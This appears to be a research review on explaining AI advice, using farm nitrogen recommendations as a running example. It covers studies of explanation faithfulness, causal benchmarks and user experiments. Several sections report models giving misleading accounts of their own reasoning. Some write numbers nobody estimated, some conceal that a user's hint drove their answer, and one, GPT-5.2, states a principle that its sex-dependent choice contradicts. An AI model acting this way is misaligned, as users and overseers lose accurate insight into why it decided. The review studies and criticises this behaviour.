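| "Apply another 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Rain washes nitrogen out of sandy soil, so your wheat is running short. The extra dose should add about 0.5 t/ha, worth 52 more than it costs." | "Your wheat needs another 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare, because spring rain washes it out of sandy soil. Expect about 0.6 t/ha more grain, worth 72 more than the nitrogen costs." |

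Nothing in the wording shows which is which. The 72 is even correct arithmetic (0.6 × 200 − 48), but nobody estimated the 0.6.

A grower or adviser can ask whether the numbers in such a reason come from an estimate or a trial. The 0.5 and the 52 do, but the 0.6 and the 72 don't.

The stated reason may not be what drove the recommendation. When software made the estimate, the recommendation came from the 0.5 tonnes and two prices, and the calculation didn't involve leaching. When the language model wrote everything, the grower could change "sandy" to "clay" and ask again. If the recommendation is still 40 kg but the stated reason is now that clay locks up nitrogen, the soil type probably had little effect on the recommendation.

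Both texts give leaching as the reason, but the estimate can't be used to distinguish leaching in the field from a lack of humus. So even the text with a sound number contains a causal claim that the language model added.

### Matching the text to its source

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP scores into prose for 400 people whom a prediction model had classed unfavourably, for example as bad credit risks. The language models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B. Particular values in a person's record sometimes triggered plausible but false statements. Similarly, if SHAP shows that heavy rain lowered a farm's yield forecast, a language model that has mostly seen rain linked to good harvests could write that the rain raised it.

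*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that catches such errors. It extracts the direction, rank and value that the prose gives each input, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends any mismatch back for correction. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) applies a stricter standard to a model that explains estimates about students. Every number in the prose must be traceable, and the baseline, contributions and remainder must add up to the stated estimate. The audit also checks for advice to treat people whom the treatment would harm. A similar check would flag a text that recommended the extra nitrogen on the humus-rich wheat field, where it loses 28 per hectare.

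These audits check a text against its source, so they can't correct errors in the source. Even an accurate account of a SHAP chart explains only the model. A claim about leaching that contains no number could also pass an audit that checks only numbers.

### What drove the answer

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Each model answered the questions with and without hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

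The reasoning did so in 39.7 per cent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with the other ten models in between. In 2025, a group led by Yanda Chen had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 with the same types of hint. The figures depend on who or what judges the reasoning. In earlier work by Young, three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

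Across Young's models, the reasoning acknowledged a user's suggestion only 53.9 per cent of the time. A farmer who writes "my neighbour is putting on another 40 kg, should I?" may therefore get a yes caused by the remark about the neighbour, but an explanation about sandy soil.

The farmer may also see less than Young did, because most users of an advisory app read only the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a keyword count is not enough to support that, since a short answer leaves out most of the thinking anyway.

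Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a more practical test: whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles of heart patients, employees and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Other language models then predicted the judgement on a slightly different profile, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is

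gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation removes 30 per cent of the errors (0.09/0.30). The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 per cent on this measure, so their explanations carried information about how they decide.

Explanations misled every observer in 7.7 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 15.1 per cent for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

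*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of itself are unlikely to reflect introspection, because the model generates them the same way as any other text, without information about how it reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues found evidence against the strongest version of this argument. In their results, a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

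The faithfulness of a model's written reasons may also depend on the kind of question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may well answer a textbook question, such as whether wheat on sand needs more nitrogen, without working anything out.

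### Questions about interventions and counterfactuals

A faithful reason can still be false, so it also matters how well language models work out causes. Earlier benchmarks mostly supplied the evidence as text, a graph or a fixed dataset. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead lets models request data and run experiments in simulated worlds whose causal structure only the researchers know.

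In one set of tasks, a model must list all the causes or effects of a variable, or choose an action, such as a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. In another, a hidden cause has reduced the output of a system such as a farm or greenhouse. The model can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommends a fix and explains the cause. A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement. The explanation must identify the measurement that reveals the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each effective control works.

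| Model | Causal questions and decisions answered correctly | Recommended a working fix | Working fix and correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91% | 30% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 86% | 33% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 50% | 43% |
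| GPT-4o | 44% | not tested | not tested |

The first column gives each model's best result among three ways of letting it use data. The other two columns come from a single run on 54 worlds, and results vary a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43 per cent at first, then 22 and 31 per cent in two repeats.

Current models are good at answering a causal question that someone else has posed but much worse at finding out what is wrong. Across the 12 models that attempted repairs, only 55 per cent of working fixes came with a correct causal explanation. A farmer could therefore receive advice that works but comes with a wrong reason, and would then rely on that reason when deciding what to do in the next field.

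No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the worlds with two independent causes, and crop fields often have two, such as a nitrogen shortage and a root disease. A simple program that used each control's correlation with the outcome only to decide what to test found a working fix in 51 per cent of worlds, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra's average of 53 per cent.

Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing agronomy doesn't help in these worlds. On a real farm, that knowledge would help, but it would also allow a model to give the usual reason for a problem without investigating the field.

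In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 59.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 55.1, Qwen3-Max 52.3 and GLM-5.1 52.0. Half of the score depends on whether the answer covers what a good answer needs. The other half depends on whether the text supports each causal step it contains, which tests coherence more than truth. The ranking is less certain than the decimals suggest, because GPT-5.4 judged the answers and has the same developer as GPT-5.5.

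Neither benchmark includes a question about what a particular field would have yielded last year with more nitrogen. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds a gap between current benchmarks and real-world needs.

### Advice that a crop model has checked

Some developers use a crop model to test what a language model proposes. In *Agri-SAGE*, Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write season-long plans for maize in Karnataka, India. The crop model APSIM simulated each plan and reported the yield and any shortage of water or nitrogen, and the language model could then revise the plan. Over ten simulated seasons, the regional guide's plan averaged 8,110 kg per hectare. The best version of the system, which compared three strategies before choosing one, averaged 9,262 kg per hectare, or 14 per cent more.

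In the drought year of 2019, this version sowed on 15 May instead of in mid-June so that the crop would finish before the worst of the drought. The simulated yield rose from 7,022 to 8,825 kg, which supports this reason. But the simulations used the whole season's weather, which a farmer can't know in May. Another version applied five tonnes of manure per hectare and tilled deeply, and the paper attributes its higher yield to soil that held water well. Because both changes were made at once, the manure's contribution can't be determined from the yield alone, but it could be by simulating the same season without manure.

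*Agri-SCHOLAR*, from the same group, avoids this hindsight. A small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, sets sensible limits for fertilizer and irrigation, and an optimizer searches within them for the plan with the highest profit in APSIM simulations. Simulated yields were on average 15 per cent higher than the regional guide's on irrigated land and 22 per cent higher on rainfed land. Field trials could well show smaller gains, because the optimizer used APSIM to choose the plans and the evaluation used it again to score them.

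Replacing the language model's limits with fixed ones based on the regional guide raised yield and profit by about 2 per cent, but it also raised the penalty for environmental damage by 20 per cent. Without any limits, the optimizer once applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Some limits are clearly essential, but the main reason to have a language model set them is to save experts the work in each new region.

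Each weekly message includes a reason. In week 4 of the 2023 season, the system recommended 211 kg of urea per hectare. The stated reason was that the crop was entering its fastest growth and would otherwise turn yellow, and that the crop model predicted no shortage of water or nitrogen under this plan. The prediction about shortages traces back to a simulation. The reason leaves out the grain price, the fertilizer price and the environmental penalties, although the optimizer used all of them. A farmer who pays twice as much for fertilizer wouldn't learn from the message that the advice might change.

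Human authors can also report inconsistent numbers. The paper states that the regional guide's plan used about 77 per cent more nitrogen than the system that season, but the doses it lists are 150 kg per hectare for the guide's plan and 180 for the system in urea alone.

### ChatGPT in a farm competition

At least one language model has managed real crops. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) summarizes an experiment in the university's farm-management competition, in which teams make the decisions for similar plots. Researchers gave ChatGPT-4o data on soil, weather and past performance and asked it for decisions throughout the season. Its plot's yield was in the top third and significantly higher than the average of the farmers' plots. The plot used irrigation water less efficiently than average and was not among the most profitable, partly because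 of simple grain-marketing decisions that the AI didn't make.

According to *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), a report by Farms.com, the team's first entry placed seventh for yield in 2024. In 2025 the team used newer AI tools with access to current weather and market data, and won the prize for highest corn yield in its category.

These results show that a language model's advice can be practical and produce good yields when researchers supervise it. They are weaker evidence about the model's advice without supervision, because the researchers sometimes adjusted its recommendations. The trial also covered only a few plots in two seasons, which is too little data to tell with much confidence whether the good yields came from the advice or from luck.

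The yields don't show whether the model's reasons were right. Suppose its stated reason for irrigating was that the crop was short of water, but the soil still held enough. The yield could have been just as high, and the only sign of the mistake would have been wasted water. The plot's low water efficiency is consistent with such a mistake, but also with other causes, such as missing weather forecasts. An unirrigated strip beside the irrigated crop would have tested the reason directly.

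GPT-4o's result in the ACED benchmark also suggests caution. It answered 44 per cent of the causal questions correctly with access to data and 40 per cent by guessing, though the guesses covered a somewhat larger set of questions. It could still give good advice on corn in Nebraska, probably because standard agronomy works well there and the causes are already known. It might give the same standard reason for a field with an unusual problem.

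## Experiments on what users learn from causal explanations

Proponents of causal models expect people to understand causal explanations better than other kinds. Psychologists have run many experiments on "causal explanations", but most of them use the term for sentences of the form "because X, the system decided Y". *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) points out that computer scientists often reserve the term for cases where a causal model is available, while psychologists use it for any statement that A happened because of B. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by calling explanations that cite a chain of events "mechanistic".

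The sentence "the software advised more nitrogen because your soil is sandy" is a causal explanation by the psychologists' definition, even if the software learned only correlations. It explains the model, and a developer can produce it without a causal graph. If people learn from such sentences, that is some evidence about the effect of the word "because" but little evidence about causal models.

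Experiments usually measure objective understanding by testing whether people can predict what the system will decide in new cases. They measure felt understanding by asking people whether an explanation was clear, helpful or satisfying. The two can differ. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a study of a diabetes app in which people who saw the app's rules said they understood its decisions better than people who saw no explanation, but predicted those decisions no better. It also cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which found that only 21 per cent of the papers included any test with users.

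### The drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues told 127 people that they were testing an app called SafeLimit, which predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses five facts: units drunk, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full. The predictions came from a standard formula for blood alcohol.

In the training phase, participants judged 40 people and saw the app's decision after each answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group saw only "John is over the limit". In the test phase, everyone judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

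| Group | People | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over no explanation, or about two more correct answers in 40. The group given causal explanations scored between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counterfactual explanations teach more than causal ones, or that causal ones teach anything. A separate test did find a reliable trend in accuracy across the three groups.

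The groups differed much more in their ratings than in their accuracy. The counterfactual group was clearly more satisfied and more trusting than the causal group. The causal group gave even lower ratings than people who got no explanation, although that difference could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation can make people feel better about a system without helping them understand how it works.

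Even the small advantage in accuracy may have little to do with the form of the explanation. The counterfactual "3 units instead of 4" shows where the limit lies for John, whereas the causal "because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen. The two kinds of explanation don't always differ in content like this. In some scenes in *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a small study of which kind people prefer in automated settings such as offices, the user could change nothing, and the two explanations differed only in wording.

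The type of fact affected learning more clearly than the type of explanation did. Between training and test, accuracy rose for cases that depended on gender or a full stomach but not for those that depended on units, weight or duration. Growers might likewise learn more from a reason about soil type than from one about kilograms of nitrogen. But the categories also had fewer values to learn, with two each for gender and stomach fullness, compared with 36 weights and 60 durations in the materials.

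### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Celar and Byrne adapted the app for four experiments and matched the content of the explanations more closely. One counterfactual explanation was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the matching causal explanation was that she was under the limit because she had drunk few. Celar and Byrne report 731 participants in total, but the group sizes they list add up to 720.

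About half of the participants used the alcohol app. The others used a fictional app, ChemSafe, that classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with new labels, so a full or empty stomach, for example, became one of two toxicity ratings. Any difference between the apps therefore came from what people already knew about the subject.

Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases with no decision or explanation. In two experiments they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two they imagined the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. For experiments 3a and 3b, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so the alcohol app might show someone as over the limit because they had drunk so little.

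| Experiment | App's decisions | Participants' task | Agreement with alcohol app | Agreement with chemicals app | Explanation type with higher agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Predict the app | 66% | 56% | Neither |
| 2 | Correct | Decide for themselves | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual |
| 3a | Reversed | Predict the app | 42% | 52% | Neither |
| 3b | Reversed | Decide for themselves | 43% | 53% | Neither |

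Guessing would match the app's decisions 50 per cent of the time. In experiment 1, participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's decisions equally well with both. Warren and colleagues had found the same gap between felt and objective understanding, although the two studies aren't fully independent, because Byrne worked on both and they used the same app. *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (Byrne, 2024) describes people's preferences as not fully aligned with their accuracy.

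Experiment 2 is the main evidence that counterfactual explanations can also improve people's decisions. The effect was small and inconsistent across the 16 cases. Decisions were better with counterfactual explanations in eight cases and with causal explanations in six, and they differed little in the other two.

A further analysis suggests a reason. Counterfactual explanations helped more when the outcome was good (an empty stomach would have put the drinker over the limit), and causal ones helped more when it was bad (the drinker was over the limit because of an empty stomach). In both cases, the more helpful explanation mentioned the bad outcome. If the same is true of farm advice, growers may learn more from explanations that mention a failed crop than from ones that mention a good harvest, whether they are causal or counterfactual.

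In the experiments with reversed decisions, prior knowledge helped protect people from being misled. Participants agreed with the alcohol app's wrong decisions only 42 or 43 per cent of the time, so they answered correctly in more than half of the cases. They also rated its explanations as much less helpful than those of the chemicals app. The chemicals app was fictional and had no true answers, so people had no way to notice that its reasons were reversed. Similarly, a grower may be unable to tell when software gives a wrong reason about a newly arrived pest.

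These results only partly support the view in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* that counterfactual explanations are more satisfying than mechanistic ones and better at helping people predict a system. Warren, Celar and their colleagues mostly confirm that people like counterfactual explanations more. But none of the three experiments in which people predicted what the app would do found that counterfactual explanations made them reliably more accurate than causal explanations did.

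The alcohol app also makes learning about the model unusually useful. Drinking on an empty stomach raises both the app's estimate and the actual level of alcohol in the blood, so a participant who learns to predict the app learns something true about drinking. If a yield model depends on harvest costs, however, someone could learn to predict its forecasts perfectly without learning anything about growing rice.

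### Ranges instead of single values

Most methods for computing counterfactual explanations, including those in the section on what-if explanations, return single values. An interval explanation instead gives a range, for example that a house would have been priced above a certain amount if its floor area were anywhere between 110 and 125 square metres. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges are easier to learn from. They split 236 people into four groups, which saw either no explanation, feature-importance scores, single-value counterfactuals, or intervals. All participants estimated house prices in three rounds.

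1. Participants saw facts about a house, the AI's price and their group's type of explanation, and estimated the true price. The interval group made smaller errors than the group without explanations. The other two groups did not do significantly better than that group.
2. They saw only the facts, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
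3. They chose whether to let the AI set the price or to do it themselves. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all ten facts. When three were hidden, the groups did not differ significantly.

Röber and colleagues found that only intervals beat the control group, but they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. These findings don't support their claim that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other types.

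The first round also may not measure understanding. People could see the AI's price, and moving their estimates closer to it would probably have made them more accurate, even without understanding the model. In the third round, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. The second round is the better test because it removes the AI's price, and the explanations made no detectable difference in that round.

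Giving people more control over the explanations doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues had 64 non-experts explore counterfactual explanations of a yes-or-no classifier in a laboratory. All participants could generate new sets of explanations as often as they liked. The settings stayed fixed in one version and varied at random in another. In a third, participants chose which features to exclude or give more weight.

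Objective understanding was about the same with all three versions. People felt they understood most with the fixed version, while those who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration. Earlier studies had sometimes found that interactive explanations improve understanding, but Kölmel and colleagues suspect this was partly because the interactive versions contained more information.

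### Explanations from an actual causal model

An older experiment did use a causal model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explained the behaviour of a program that had learned by trial and error to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. They drew a causal graph of a simplified version of the game by hand. In it, supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the program destroys. Each arrow corresponds to an action, such as training soldiers. While the program was learning, the software used records of play to estimate the equations relating these quantities.

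The software explains an action by following the arrows from that action to the goal and reporting the beginning and end of the chain. It explains why the program did not do something else by comparing two chains. In one example, the program builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The program has one depot, and the best number, as estimated from the equations, is three. The software answers that the program needs more depots because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

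The researchers recruited 120 people online and divided them equally among four groups. Each person watched five short clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about the program's actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8.

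| Explanation | Mean score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable ("Action A is likely to increase variable P") | 8.97 |
| Causal, with extra detail | 10.20 |
| Causal, short | 10.90 |

The short causal explanations significantly improved people's predictions compared with both no explanation and relevant-variable explanations. The gain over no explanation was slightly more than one extra correct prediction in eight. The detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than either alternative, so explaining the causes more fully may not help people more.

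Ratings differed less between the groups than scores did. People found the short causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but they didn't report significantly better understanding, and trust didn't differ significantly either. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to learning, since people here learned more without feeling that they understood more, while people in the drink-driving study preferred some explanations even though they learned little more from them than from others.

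This experiment comes closer than the others to comparing a causal model with a simpler source of reasons. But the simpler explanation, "Action A is likely to increase variable P", is also a causal claim. The causal explanations added the program's goal and how the action is linked to it. The experiment suggests that it helps to know what an action is for, but it does not show that causal reasons are better than correlational ones.

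### A good idea, or the program's reason?

A later paper by the same team, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the method's equations describe the game and not how the program chooses its actions. The explanations therefore show why an action is a good idea, which may not be why the program chose it. In the terms used here, the researchers had explained the outcome but tested whether people could predict the model. This works as long as the program plays well, because a good player usually chooses good actions.

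Their new method trains a small decision tree to imitate the program and takes the reasons from the tree. The tree predicted 97 per cent of the StarCraft program's actions, compared with 91 to 95 per cent for the causal equations. The gap was larger in a simple game about driving a car up a hill, where the tree predicted 89 per cent and the equations 58 to 70 per cent.

The software still uses the causal graph to remove any reason that isn't on the causal path from the action to the goal. In one example, the tree's choice depended on the number of soldiers and barracks, but the final explanation mentions only the soldiers. Leaving out the barracks makes the explanation more sensible as an account of the game, even though they affected the tree's decision.

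The method also predicts which later action the present one makes possible. The researchers added this after studying how people explain such programs in their own words and finding that many people mentioned what the program would do next. For example, an explanation might be that the program is training soldiers so that it can attack.

Each of the 90 people in a test saw three game scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each, and made four predictions per scenario. In the shared task, they chose the action that would best help the program, rather than predicting its next move.

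| Scenario | No explanation | Earlier causal explanation | With the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% correct | 50 or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Shared task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

In the paper, the original causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the first scenario, and only in a test that treats each person's four answers as independent (p = 0.019). A comparison of people's total scores in that scenario gave p = 0.056. Even the team that invented these explanations thus had difficulty reproducing their benefit.

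The new explanations worked better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than the earlier causal ones only in the shared task. This makes sense, because people who have to cooperate with a program need to know its plan. A grower may have the same need. The advice "Leave the nitrogen until April" is easier to act on if it continues "so that you can split the rest between two later dates".

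Farm software can also explain a recommendation with a sound reason that played no part in producing it. A grower may learn something true about nitrogen from that explanation and still be unable to tell when the software will give bad advice.

### What people come to believe about the world

Being able to predict a system's output is of limited use to people who want to change an outcome. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether an explanation of the model changes what people believe about causes in the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system predicted that Tom earns less than £30,000. A third group learned this too and also saw a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors.

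Some of the factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly affect salary. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and some, such as owning an office plant, have no obvious connection with it. The explanations presented them all in the same way. For example, participants read that if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

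For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The second rating measured causal belief, because buying a plant to earn more makes sense only if plants raise salaries.

People who saw the explanations recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups. Their expectations about who earns more were no higher than those of people who saw only the prediction, so the explanations had not simply made the factors look like better predictors. The effect was small overall and absent for the degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already regarded as causes.

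A second experiment, with 271 people, replicated the effect and tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note warning that correlation is not causation. For people who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. People who saw explanations with the note gave weaker recommendations than those who saw them without it, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only a prediction.

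Farm software that explains forecasts could easily include a note like this. However, the note may have worked partly by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted. It also doesn't identify which factors are causes. Recommendations were lower for almost all of the factors, while an adviser would want people to stop recommending the office plant but still recommend the degree. Distinguishing the two requires causal knowledge, which a causal model could supply if its graph is correct.

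Feature scores can change beliefs too. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied laypeople playing an investment game and property professionals estimating the listing prices of real German flats. Participants decided alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and a feature-based explanation. In the game, the laypeople decided whether to invest with a borrower who might not repay. According to the paper's supplement, the borrowers were people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study.

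The explanations changed how much weight people gave each piece of information and their general understanding of how things work. People revised that understanding selectively, in line with what they already believed, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. The changes also affected decisions in related areas. For example, a grower who has always believed that one variety yields best might accept a chart that scores it highly, ignore one that doesn't, and then apply the belief to another farm where the software has never been used.

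This study is also rare in testing professionals. Most of the other experiments recruited members of the public online, and none used farmers. Professionals have more knowledge to help them reject a bad reason, but Bauer and colleagues give grounds to doubt that they will always use that knowledge well.

### The missing comparison

Many studies examine how people respond to different kinds of explanation. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) alone reports 13 experiments with 2,756 participants. But none of the experiments described here gives two groups the same advice, explains it to one from a causal model and to the other from a correlational one, and tests what each has learned. So the claim that causal models make advice easier to understand has little direct support. The best evidence is a modest improvement in participants' predictions of a game-playing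 program's behavior, and the follow-up reproduced it only weakly.

The source of an explanation also has no obvious effect on how easy it is to understand, because people read the sentence and don't see the analysis behind it. If two reasons are equally short and clear, readers will probably understand them equally well, and the advantage of a good causal model would be that what they learn is true. Detecting that advantage would require asking users about fields rather than software.

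For example, suppose extra nitrogen helps most on fields that get no manure, and growers spread manure mainly near the farmyard. Two systems both recommend more nitrogen for a distant field without manure. One gives the reason "because the field is far from the yard", and the other "because the field gets no manure". Researchers could then ask growers about a nearby field without manure and a distant field with it, and compare their answers with field trials.

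| Test field | Expected after reading "far from the yard" | Expected after reading "no manure" | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the yard, no manure | Small gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Far from the yard, manured | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |

Both groups might predict their own software perfectly and feel that they understood it, and only their answers to the questions about the fields would differ. Another group could read an equally clear reason from a causal graph with a wrong arrow. If these growers did as badly as those who read about the distance from the yard, that would suggest that the benefit depends on whether the reason is true, not on its causal form.

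## Experiments on deciding with causal information

A causal model can be useful without explaining any software. For example, an adviser could show a grower a diagram of what affects yield and let the grower decide. This only helps if people can use such diagrams, which developers rarely check. *Quantifying the Utility of Complexity and Feedback Loops in Causal Models* (Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, 2023) reviewed 234 papers on causal discovery from five AI conferences between 2000 and 2022. Most judged a method by how accurately it recovered the true graph, and none tested whether people could use the result for a task.

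Samantha Kleinberg, a computer scientist at the Stevens Institute of Technology, and Jessecae Marsh, a psychologist at Lehigh University, have run a series of experiments on how people use causal information to make decisions. Participants receive facts about the world, such as what affects body weight, rather than reasons for an AI system's decision. They choose an action for a fictional person, and the researchers count how often participants pick the best one.

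### Advice for a new student

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,800 people online for the first experiment and analysed the answers of 1,718. Participants read about Jane, who has just started college and wants to avoid gaining weight while making friends and keeping up with her studies. They chose the one thing she should do: walk for 30 minutes every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid hanging out with friends, or watch less TV. The researchers counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change.

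A third of the participants saw only the question, a third also read a short text on what affects body weight, and a third saw the same facts as a diagram with a plus or minus sign on each arrow. The extra information was true and relevant, but it made decisions worse. Diet was the better choice, and 88.8 per cent of people without the information chose it, compared with 82.7 per cent of those given the text and 80.1 per cent of those given the diagram.

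The diagram may have drawn some people towards weaker causes simply by showing them. With the diagram, the share choosing the weekend walk rose from 9.1 to 14.5 per cent, and the share choosing to avoid friends rose from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent. Exercise and social life both appear in the diagram as influences on weight. Watching TV doesn't correspond to anything in it, and hardly anyone chose that option with or without the diagram. The diagram also had little chance to help, since nearly nine in ten people already knew the answer.

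### Diabetes and retirement savings

Zheng and colleagues suspected that people's own experience of managing their weight made it harder for them to answer correctly, so they asked a second group about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and usually meets his friends for hamburgers. The best answer was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride. A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants and asked how confident they were. The fourth used new questions about making retirement savings safer and lowering the risk of diabetes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

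| Experiment and question | No information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight | 88.8 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| 2. Managing diabetes, people without diabetes | 69.9 | – | 86.6 |
| 2. Managing diabetes, people with type 2 | 61.5 | – | 50.0 |
| 3. Weight | 89.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| 3. Managing diabetes, people without diabetes | 66.9 | – | 86.6 |
| 4. Retirement savings | 70.3 | 58.0 (text and diagram combined) | |
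| 4. Preventing diabetes, people without diabetes | 68.9 | 56.8 | 74.7 |
| 4. Preventing diabetes, people with type 2 | 100 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

In the first three experiments, causal information made decisions worse on the familiar topic and better on the unfamiliar one. Confidence followed the same pattern. On the weight question, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6 per cent without information to 69.5 per cent with the diagram. On the diabetes question, it rose from 41.7 to 68.8 per cent among people without diabetes.

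The results for people with diabetes are much less certain. Only 23 took part in the second experiment, and the fall in their accuracy could easily be due to chance. The fall in the fourth experiment is statistically significant but comes from 19 people.

The fourth experiment also makes the contrast less clear. The diagram's benefit for people without diabetes was no longer significant, and the text doesn't seem to have helped them. On the savings question, causal information lowered accuracy whether or not people had managed a retirement plan. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic can feel familiar to people who have heard a lot about it, even if they have never made decisions about it. This is plausible, but they didn't measure familiarity.

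The same participants answered three questions about invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches. They got about 80 per cent right, compared with 57.5 per cent (text) and 65.2 per cent (diagram) for the two real topics. This shows that people can read causal diagrams. It is weaker evidence that prior knowledge lowered the scores on the real topics, because the invented questions may have been easier.

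### A benefit that became a harm

In another 2020 study, *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh asked 165 people without diabetes five questions about preventing or managing it. In the comparison group, people without a diagram answered 74.8 per cent correctly, and those with one 60.1 per cent. In a second experiment, the figures were 72.1 and 58.6 per cent. Kleinberg and Marsh describe this as a replication of the earlier harm. But in the earlier study, people without diabetes had done better with a diagram, so unfamiliarity with a topic is not enough to make a diagram useful.

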